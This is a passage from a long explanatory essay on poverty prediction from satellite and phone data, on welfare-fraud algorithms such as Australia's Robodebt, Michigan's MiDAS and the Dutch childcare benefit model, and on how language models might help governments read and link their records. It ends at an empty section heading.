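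Napoleon's surveyors had to visit every commune and assign each plot to an owner before anyone could tax it. A model can use satellite images or phone records to estimate a village's wealth, even if the villagers keep redistributing their plots every seven years. Apart from the few people in the sample, nobody has to take a surname, register a field or answer a question. The villagers may not know about the estimate, so they have little chance to object.

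Standard categories still matter because these models are trained on questionnaire data that uses them. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) trains its satellite model on the International Wealth Index, which scores households from 0 to 100 on possessions such as a television, a car and a flush toilet. The index doesn't count livestock, so a model trained on it may rate a family with a large herd as poor, even if the herd is visible in the images.

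### Rwandan phones and African villages

Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, showed that the method could work for individuals. They matched Rwandans' call records to their answers in a phone survey, which had 856 respondents according to Blumenstock (2018). The correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the predictions accounted for about 46% of the variation in wealth. The researchers then predicted the wealth of about 1.5 million phone users and averaged the results to map wealth across the country. Averaging cancels out many individual errors, so such a map can be quite accurate even if many individual predictions are poor.

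Satellite researchers had plenty of images but few surveyed villages to train their models on. Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, solved this by first training a neural network to predict from a daytime image how brightly a place is lit at night. Training examples for that task are almost unlimited. They then used the features the network had learned to predict survey results in Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Malawi and Rwanda. The predictions explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic outcomes. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Rwandan phone result, because a village's average is easier to predict than one person's wealth.

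### What newer satellite models can detect

Researchers now often start from a general-purpose model trained only on images. The model learns to describe images in numbers that need not match any human category, which is called a learned representation. AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind, describes each small patch of land with 64 numbers, none of which stands for anything as simple as "road" or "roof". *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025) used these numbers to map wealth in 25 African countries. The data took up 45.6 megabytes, instead of the 51.5 gigabytes that ordinary satellite images would have needed, so a small statistical office could handle it on one computer.

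Satellite embeddings help less with conditions that are harder to see from above. *AlphaEarth Satellite Embeddings for Modelling Climate Sensitive Diseases Towards Global Health Resilience* (2026) reports that adding the embeddings to a model of respiratory infections among children in 11 countries raised the share of variation explained from 15.7% to 20.6%.

Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, built a model called Tempov to track wealth over time. They trained it on three million pairs of images, each pair showing the same settlement in two seasons of one year, to teach it to ignore the difference between green and dry fields. After further training on household surveys, it explained 63% of the variation in local wealth across Africa.

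Changes in wealth are harder to measure, because a family that loses its income keeps its roof for years, and the images before and after can be identical. Zheng and colleagues tested Tempov on changes between censuses ten years apart. Trained on the full results of both censuses, it explained 69% of the variation in local wealth changes in Malawi and 46% in Mozambique, where older models often did little better than chance. With only 5% of the earlier census, it explained 31% and 29%.

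Even so, old records can be worse. Zheng and colleagues found that using Mozambique's 2007 census to estimate local wealth in 2017 was less accurate than assuming every place had average wealth.

National accuracy figures can also make a map look more useful than it is. Much of the accuracy of satellite maps comes from telling towns from countryside, and accuracy drops substantially when comparing towns with each other or rural areas with each other. A ministry choosing among poor rural districts needs to know how well the map distinguishes between those districts. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) therefore judges maps by how many of the poorest areas in a reference ranking they identify.

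Phone predictions vary even more. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same analysis in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlations between predictions and survey answers were:

| Survey measure | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
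| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Phone records thus give some idea of who has been poor for a long time, but almost no idea of who is short of food this month. The asset predictions were best in Togo, where the sample covered the whole country, and worst in Afghanistan, where it covered only rural households in one province.

### How Togo chose whom to pay

In April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working, the government launched a cash programme called Novissi. The government had no register of poor households, and its 2011 census contained nothing about wealth, so officials used the voter register, which listed occupations. They paid more than half a million informal workers, mostly around the capital. People applied for and received the money on basic mobile phones.

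The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, and *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers helped. They used a satellite wealth map to identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. To find the poorest people there, they surveyed 8,915 phone users in September 2020, obtained call records from both phone companies, and trained a model to predict daily consumption from these records. The budget covered 29% of registrants, so the programme paid those whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day. Between November 2020 and August 2021, it sent monthly payments of $15.50 to women and $13 to men, reaching 138,589 people.

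The researchers then calculated how many of the poorest 29% of phone users each method would have missed, both in the rural programme and in a simulated national one:

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
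| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Household assets, from a social register | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score, from a register | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test, from a register | no data | 37% |

A proxy means test estimates consumption from facts an interviewer can check, such as family size and roof material. Aiken and colleagues report that phone targeting reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with geographic targeting, but increased them by 9–35% compared with a full register. These changes are relative, so a fall from 67% to 53% is reported as 21%.

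Among 1,000 rural phone users, 290 would be poor by this definition, and the programme could pay 290 people. Choosing them by phone records would reach about 136 of the poor and pay 154 others, while choosing by prefecture would reach about 113 of the poor. The improvement is worth having in an emergency, but more than half of the money still goes to people who are not poor. "Poor" is also an estimate, because the phone survey was too short to measure consumption. The researchers instead used a proxy means test, which captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The register in the comparison is also idealised, because its data are fresh and its formula was fitted to the same survey.

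Paying the people who spent least on calls would have been easy to explain, but in the rural programme it did little better than choosing recipients at random, and people could easily have gamed it. The more accurate model used hundreds of features, so rejected applicants would have had trouble finding out why they were turned down.

These figures leave out everybody without a phone. In a 2018–19 survey, 71% of rural men owned one but only 33% of rural women did. Among phone users, the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but it could not assess women without phones. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of attempts failed. About 27% of registrations came from numbers with no recent call history, so the model had no data for them.

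Aiken and colleagues also found that using a model or phone records about 18 months out of date reduced the share of payments reaching the poor by 5 to 7 percentage points, which was nearly all of the method's advantage over choosing recipients by prefecture. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network the year before.

### Asking the neighbours instead

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone records with older methods of finding poor households in southern Bangladesh, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. They measured consumption in 5,006 households and had residents of 180 neighbourhoods meet to decide which of their neighbours were worst off. A proxy means test found 52% of the poorest 21% of households, phone records found 32% and the neighbourhood meetings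 found 26%, compared with the 21% that drawing lots would have found.

The meetings were more likely than the other two methods to choose widows and widowers, so their poor result may not mean that residents knew little about who needed help. Residents may have known about hardships that a consumption survey doesn't capture, or thought that widows deserved help regardless of what they spent. When people ranked their neighbours privately, the rankings matched consumption better than the public ones did, so some knowledge may also have been lost in the meetings. Only 4% of households had no phone, and they were no poorer than the rest, so lack of a phone mattered much less than in Togo.

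Phone targeting can still be the best choice because it is cheap. If a government has $10 million to give away and must screen a million households, visiting them at $4 each would use 40% of the money. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with small budgets and many households to screen.

Phone records and surveys can also complement each other. In Afghanistan, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026), phone records identified families eligible for an anti-poverty programme about as well as survey measures of poverty did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Given a random eligible family and a random ineligible one, the combined method ranked the eligible family as needier 78% of the time.

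### Why predictions crowd towards the average

If a comfortable teacher and a trader deep in debt use their phones in the same way, a model minimises its squared error by predicting the average for people like them, which is too low for the teacher and too high for the trader. Predictions therefore vary less than the truth. For a well-fitted model, the relationship is

variance of predictions = *R*² × variance of true values

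where *R*² is the share of variation that the model explains. In the Bangladeshi data, surveyed consumption ran up to roughly $40 per person a day, while phone-based predictions stayed between about $4 and $9.

This squeezing matters most for counting the very poor. Suppose consumption follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 40, and the poverty line is 50. About 10.6% of people are poor. If a model explains a quarter of the variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of 20, and 0.6% of them fall below the line. A minister who counted the poor from these predictions would conclude that almost nobody was poor. Ranking people is less affected, because squeezing the predictions doesn't change their order. Novissi could therefore still pay the 29% with the lowest predictions.

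*Beyond Point Predictions* gives officials a range for each neighbourhood's wealth, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. A wide range shows them where to send interviewers, though it doesn't improve the estimate itself.

### Cash payments that phone records missed

Predictions can also mislead a government about whether a policy works. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues tested this in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023) with 49,083 people who registered for the rural Novissi programme. Some, chosen at random, received money at once and the rest months later. Interviews with 9,511 people showed that the payments had improved food security by 0.06 standard deviations and mental health by 0.07, which are small effects but clearly distinguishable from zero.

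The researchers then ignored the interviews and predicted everyone's situation from phone records, using a model trained before the payments began. The estimated effect on food security was −0.003. A model trained on the later interviews also failed to detect the improvement in food security, though it did find a smaller gain in mental health. The models explained less than 5% of the variation in such outcomes, so they could barely detect an improvement. A ministry that relied on phone records might have cancelled a programme that was improving food security.

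Satellite images have done better where a policy changes something visible. In Kenya, families who received a single payment of $1,000 improved their houses. Estimates of the effect based on images were similar to those based on surveys, though noisier.

A model can also overstate a programme's effect. If it has learned that villages with roads are richer, it will predict more wealth wherever the government builds a road. Officials who used it to evaluate a road-building programme would conclude that roads made villages richer, even if nobody there earned more.

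### Correcting a map with a small survey

Officials can correct these errors if they interview a random sample of the places or people they care about. They compare each survey answer with the model's prediction and add the average difference to the average prediction:

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (survey − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts average wealth of 51 in villages with a new road and 50 in similar villages without one. Interviewers visit a sample of each and find that the predictions are 5 points too low in villages with the road and 1 point too low in the others. The corrected averages are 56 and 51, so the road's effect is 5 points instead of 1. Officials have to correct the two groups separately, because a single correction for all villages would leave the estimated effect at 1. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues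 developed a general version of this approach called prediction-powered inference.

A good model reduces the number of interviews needed. If it explains 63% of the variation, only 37% remains for the survey to measure, so 1,000 surveyed places give about as precise an average as 2,700 would without the model. If it explains 5%, as with food security in Togo, 1,000 interviews give only about as precise an average as 1,050 would without it.

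A small sample can also update the model itself. Tempov lost accuracy when Zheng and colleagues trained it on a sparse Malawian survey from 2016 and applied it to 2018, but it recovered quickly once they added 5% of the 2018 census data. In another test, it used data from 144 surveyed places and matched rival models that used the whole survey. In the four-country comparison, accuracy with phone records rose rapidly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 interviews and more slowly after that. An updated model's averages can still be wrong, so officials need to check them against interviews kept out of the training data.

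### The end of the Demographic and Health Surveys

Many satellite wealth models get their ground truth from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States funded from 1984. Interviewers asked comparable questions about health and possessions in over 90 countries, and researchers could use the answers for free. The map used to select Togo's poorest cantons came from models trained on these surveys in neighbouring countries, and Tempov's map of Africa used surveys from 34 countries.

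The United States ended the programme in January 2025 as part of wider cuts to foreign aid. In *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee, Abdel Ghany (2026) reports that the programme had carried out more than 450 surveys and was the only source for annual estimates of child or adult mortality in 86 countries. Interim money from the Gates Foundation let some unfinished surveys continue, and UNICEF runs household surveys on many of the same subjects. But in August 2026 Abdel Ghany still described the closure as a loss of the world's health data infrastructure.

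Zheng and colleagues present satellite models as especially useful now that there is less money for surveys. That is reasonable for the next few years, since a model can use a small survey to make estimates for a much larger area. But researchers used the DHS to test models as well as to train them. Even that test was imprecise, because the programme protected respondents by shifting the coordinates of each surveyed location at random, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 10 in the countryside. Without new interviews, researchers could still apply a model trained on surveys from before 2025 to satellite images from 2030 and get a detailed map of every district, but they would have no way to find out which districts it had wrong.

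## Welfare-fraud algorithms that misread claimants

Togo's government used phone records to decide whom to pay. Other governments run automated checks to find people they have overpaid. A mistake in these checks can do more harm, because a claimant who can't prove the state wrong may have to repay money she has already spent on rent. Officials in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people in this way. The schemes failed at different points, so a remedy for one might have done little for another.

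### A year's income divided by 26

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed earnings for the whole year. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services assumed that claimants had earned the same amount every fortnight. A computer compared this average with what each claimant had reported while on benefits. If the two differed and the claimant did not explain why, the department declared a debt.

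Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. While out of work, she claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| Each fortnight | In work | Out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
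| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | A$200 |

She reported her earnings truthfully and owes nothing, but the department demands A$400 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. By the same reasoning, the state underpaid her by A$200 in every fortnight she worked, but she gets no credit for this because she wasn't claiming then. The errors tend to disadvantage claimants because people claim when they are earning less than usual.

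The annual total shows what someone earned in each of the year's 26 fortnights only if their earnings were steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the data for a Royal Commission into the scheme, reports on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over a year. More than 90% of those with variable incomes at times had an income that differed from the average by over A$100 a fortnight.

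The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds and money from their bank accounts. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

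Australia is still compensating people for Robodebt. A first settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission led to a second, approved by Beach in June 2026, which provides up to a further A$475 million. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Those who qualify can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which could take until July 2028. The government expected to make the first payments before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

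### Silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. When a claim disagreed with an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who sued in *Zynda v. Arwood* (2015) said the questionnaires often went to online accounts they no longer used, and that the agency treated ten days' silence as fraud. The agency could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 demand. The state later acknowledged that no human had checked the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

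A discrepancy might show that somebody was overpaid, but fraud also requires intent. In MiDAS cases, a claimant's failure to answer a message she had never seen was not evidence of intent. Both Michigan and the Australian department left claimants to explain discrepancies, but Michigan also accused them of dishonesty.

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the agency reversed 85% of those the computer had decided alone and 44% of those in which an investigator had taken part. In a partial count of such cases, 72% of the reversals involved averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).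 Michigan's mistake was much the same as Australia's, except that Australia averaged annual income.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could, in most circumstances, sue the state for damages when its officers violated their constitutional rights, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Many others wrongly accused did not qualify, partly because of limits on when the state first took their money, Michigan Public (2022) reported.

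### A missing €100 and a debt of €9,000

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents contribute a share of the cost. For years, officials interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing. If childcare cost €10,000 a year and the benefit covered €9,000, a mother who could document only €900 of her €1,000 share would have to repay the full €9,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

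From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model to give new benefit applications a risk score. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that lacking Dutch nationality raised the score. Applicants with the highest scores had to produce paperwork for officials who did not know why the model had selected them. These officials therefore had to check everything, and the rules were so strict that even a trivial gap could ruin a family. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the administration €2.75 million.

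It is hard to say how many families the model harmed, because investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, and officials were still assessing claims for further losses.

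People often confuse this model with SyRI, a separate Dutch system that combined several agencies' records on matters such as work, debts and housing to flag people for investigation. The government refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked. The court didn't need to find that SyRI had misjudged any particular person.

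### What journalists found in Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate. The city stopped using it in 2021 after its auditors warned of possible bias. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, then obtained the model and the data behind it, and published its findings with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

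The model used 315 pieces of information about each person and had been trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. The journalists entered profiles of invented people and changed one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise it. Some of the information came from caseworkers' notes, which the city had converted into ones and zeros. A favourable remark about a claimant's appearance could count the same as an unfavourable one, because the data recorded only that a caseworker had made a remark.

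A higher score for mothers doesn't alone prove that the model was wrong about them, because they may make more mistakes on complicated forms, and the city's data did not separate mistakes from deliberate fraud. But the city had not investigated a representative sample of claimants, so it had poor evidence about groups it had seldom checked.

### Why most flags are wrong when fraud is rare

Even a much better model would mostly flag innocent people, just as the layoff forecast would have sent most advance payments to workers who kept their jobs. Suppose 20,000 of 1,000,000 claimants, or 2%, commit fraud. A model that flags 80% of them and 5% of everybody else would flag 16,000 people who committed fraud and 49,000 who did not.

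| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |

The model is right about nearly 95% of claimants, but only about 25% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share *p* of people commit fraud and the model flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of honest people, then

share of flags that are correct = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

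If the fraud rate falls to 1%, the share of correct flags drops to 14%, although the model itself is no worse.

Flags like these can still help officials decide whose files to read. If they checked 65,000 people at random, they would expect to find 1,300 cases of fraud, compared with 16,000 among the people flagged. But if the agency stopped payments as soon as the model flagged someone, 49,000 honest people would lose their income. If officials reviewed every flag first but wrongly confirmed a tenth of the false ones, 4,900 honest people would still lose theirs.

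### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Amsterdam knew about these scandals when it built Smart Check, a model meant to identify welfare applications that needed closer review. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, and the council opposed the project.

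The first version still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. It did not use nationality, but other characteristics can carry some of the same information. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which reduced the difference in their tests. In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, and the city abandoned it.

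Amsterdam also had to decide what it meant by fair. Suppose the model in the table above catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people in each of two groups. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other commit fraud, 25% of flags are correct in the first group and 40% in the second. To make flags equally reliable in both groups, the city would have to accept different error rates for honest people. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that such conflicts are unavoidable when the underlying rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

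Smart Check shows the value of careful testing, because the city found the problem before it had used the system for years. It also shows that good intentions and good results on old data are not enough. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who may be biased too. Their bias is harder to measure because the city cannot run invented applicants through a caseworker's judgment as it can through an algorithm.

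### Newer cases in Europe

In autumn 2025, The Detail and The Guardian revealed that the British tax authority, HMRC, had stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because it inferred from incomplete travel records that they had emigrated. Some parents had left from Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the records showed no return. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records that would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. It apologised and brought the check back.

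In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found in 2024 that a model used to check parental benefit claims disproportionately flagged women, low earners and people with a foreign background. The social insurance agency stopped using it in 2025. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) raised similar concerns about Denmark's benefits authority, which used dozens of models and disputed the findings. The Dutch government set aside €61 million in 2024 to repay more than 10,000 students after its student finance agency's checks indirectly discriminated against those with a migrant background.

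France's family benefits agency scores millions of households on their risk of being overpaid. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of earlier versions and reported in 2023 that a low income raised a household's score. Fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court in October 2024 to stop the scoring, and more joined them in 2025. The agency may be right that poor households have more overpayments, since their incomes change more often and the rules for their benefits are complicated. Even if the scores are accurate, poor people could still spend far more time than others answering inspectors' questions.

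### Fraud, human error and political choice

Governments have good reasons to look for wrongful payments. The British government estimated that fraud cost it about £6.5 billion in 2024–25, or 2.2% of benefit spending. After Michigan's agency had handed fraud decisions back to its staff, it made large errors in claimants' favor during the pandemic. Bridge Michigan reported that state auditors estimated the agency had paid $10.2 billion to ineligible or potentially ineligible people. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported that the final audit identified over $245 million in payments on ineligible claims, including some to people in prison. In Australia, by contrast, the Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule.

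Some of the people Robodebt pursued did owe money. The settlement includes a category for people whose debts, when recalculated without averaging, were at least as large as what the government had already taken.

The Australian computer also worked correctly when it averaged income by dividing it by 26. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said the method of assessing income would not change. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official had intentionally misled another department while the proposal was being prepared, and that a second had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It cleared four others of corrupt conduct. In the Netherlands, politicians had demanded a crackdown after 2013 news reports about gangs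 claiming benefits for Bulgarians, and judges enforced the all-or-nothing rule.

People therefore deserve most of the blame for these schemes, but automation made the harm much larger. The Australian department went from following up about 20,000 discrepancies a year to starting about 20,000 a week under Robodebt, too many for staff to handle by hand. The Royal Commission called the removal of human involvement at the outset a key factor in the harm. A caseworker could phone an employer and learn that a claimant had worked for only half the year, a check the automated system could not make.

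### What appeals could have told the state

Officials expected Robodebt to save A$4.772 billion, a forecast that did not distinguish false debts from real ones. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million. To identify false debts, the department running the scheme needed information from people who knew what claimants had earned each fortnight. Claimants were already offering this information in complaints and in appeals to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decisions with its own.

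In March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have made the case public, but first-level rulings like Carney's were not published, so other claimants could not cite them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that 431 tribunal decisions doubted debts based on averaging and 114 accepted them. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives the first figure as 424. By either count, the tribunal doubted the debts in almost four-fifths of these cases.

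The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read Carney's ruling. She also said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is fewer than three decisions a month for each person, though they had other work too.

Officials could also have learned a lot by counting lost appeals. Suppose an agency normally loses 20% of its appeals. It should expect to lose about 6 of the first 30 appeals against a new scheme, and would lose 12 or more by chance only about once in a hundred times. If it loses 24, something is almost certainly wrong with the scheme, and officials can find this out within months.

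People who appeal are not a random sample, since those with the strongest cases may be more likely to try. In Michigan, only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When the state later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, it still reversed 70% of them. Appeals had overstated the error rate somewhat, but assuming that unchallenged findings were correct would have been a much larger mistake. State auditors found that many people had not received proper notice in time to appeal. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the queue of appeals had grown to more than 26,000 by April 2015. An agency can get a better estimate of its error rate by rechecking a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

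An agency can also hide its errors by conceding individual cases. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her Robodebt in court in February 2019, the department recalculated the debt within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. It did the same with a second claimant, Deanna Amato, before the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A count of lost appeals would miss cases that end this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) therefore recommends that agencies report settlements and withdrawals to senior executives every quarter, along with the share of decisions overturned.

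Better reports to senior officials would probably have helped in 2016. By 2017 some of those officials knew enough to be worried and were keeping the information from others. They withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman when he first asked for it. The head of the department stopped consultants from delivering a nearly finished report on the scheme's faults. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice on averaging, which went unused for more than a year. The scheme was finally ended by litigation, in which the department could not choose who saw the evidence.

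A postscript to the Ombudsman's 2024 report covers a different method that the Department of Social Services had used to spread income across fortnights when calculating older debts. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on the department's method for recalculating these debts. Two months later, the department announced it would review the debts according to its own interpretation of the law.

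## The case that AI lets human rulers see more

The Australian appeals branch had some of the best evidence that Robodebt was going wrong, but it could not read 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. The decisions were in plain English and already in the government's files. A language model could have read them all in a day and listed the ones that rejected income averaging.

People who expect AI to help governments observe society generalise from cases like this. They argue that governments already hold more information than officials can read, and that language models can read free text, link files and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A minister or a judge can use the answers without special training. Human leaders could therefore observe much that forms and categories used to hide. In control theory terms, society has always produced outputs that revealed more about its condition,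 but nobody had time to work through them.

Governments hold more information than they can read. The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of an American air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number in the standard took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. An official who spent a minute on each comment would need nearly six years of full-time work to read them all. Agencies cope by giving most of their attention to parties that might sue.

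### Reading what people wrote

The British government has tried using a language model to read such comments. In 2025 its Consult tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked the tool's work and reported that their corrections barely changed how the themes ranked. The government runs about 500 consultations a year and estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of work on them.

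Results with case files were more mixed. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a tool that summarised interview transcripts and reported that it saved caseworkers 23 minutes a case. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and fewer than half of the users thought the tool gave them the correct information. Models have improved, so the error rate would probably be lower today, but faster decisions would still not necessarily be better.

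A tool can also rank themes correctly but hide an important comment. If 1,999 people complain about the price of a licence and one nurse reports that a legal filler reacts badly with a common medicine, the tool can bury the nurse's comment under "safety". *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argues that public comments are most valuable when officials learn something new from them. He says language models are good at grouping common points but poor at recognising what is both specific and novel.

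Berliner wrote in 2024, and an agency can now tell a model to look for comments that fit none of the themes. Without a model, people would not carefully read all 700,000 comments anyway. An agency could test a tool by planting a few unusual comments among the rest and counting how many reach an official.

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) contrast thin descriptions, such as a hospital's average length of stay, with thick ones, which explain what an event means to the people involved. Two patients may each spend four days in hospital, but afterwards one can climb her own stairs again and the other has to leave her home. Until now only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so no large organisation could use many of them. Kommers and colleagues think language models could do part of this work for millions of cases. Their position paper has no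 measured results, and they describe preserving several interpretations of the same event as an unsolved problem.

A land register built this way would replace the single "owner" column with a paragraph on who ploughs the field, who grazes animals on it and who owns the walnuts. No minister could read a million such paragraphs, so a model would still have to summarize them. But officials could choose the categories when a question came up rather than before the survey. If a ministry became interested in grazing rights ten years later, it would still have them on file.

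### Joining the files

Some facts appear only when somebody combines several files. In the earlier example of the family with a damp flat, a sick child and rent arrears, three departments each held part of the explanation. Farrell and Shalizi imagine paperwork in a Nebraska field office that becomes valuable when combined with statistics from Florida and national data in Washington. They think language models can help remarkably well with combining such material, partly because the models can translate between the jargons of different offices. They add that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how offices work, which an easy translation may hide.

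The United States has been linking federal files on a large scale, mostly by older methods. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to open all unclassified records to officials he designated, and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Homeland Security then connected Social Security records to SAVE, a system for checking immigrants' status, so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls.

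Texas checked about 18 million voters and in October 2025 announced that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens". In Travis County, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already proved their citizenship to the state's driver-licensing agency. Social Security records are often out of date for people who became citizens after getting their number. Linking the files brought this outdated information into decisions about voting, a use nobody had designed the records for.

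The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, also asked the tax service for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The tax service matched about 47,000 of them. A federal judge blocked further sharing in November 2025, and in February 2026 she found that the tax service had broken the confidentiality law more than 42,000 times. If immigrants respond by no longer filing tax returns, the government will no longer see income it used to tax.

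These cases show that linked files help a government find particular people, but they are weak evidence for the larger claim about AI, because matching names and numbers doesn't require a language model. There is much less evidence about the kind of linking Farrell and Shalizi describe, in which a model connects free text from many offices.

### The scrutable state

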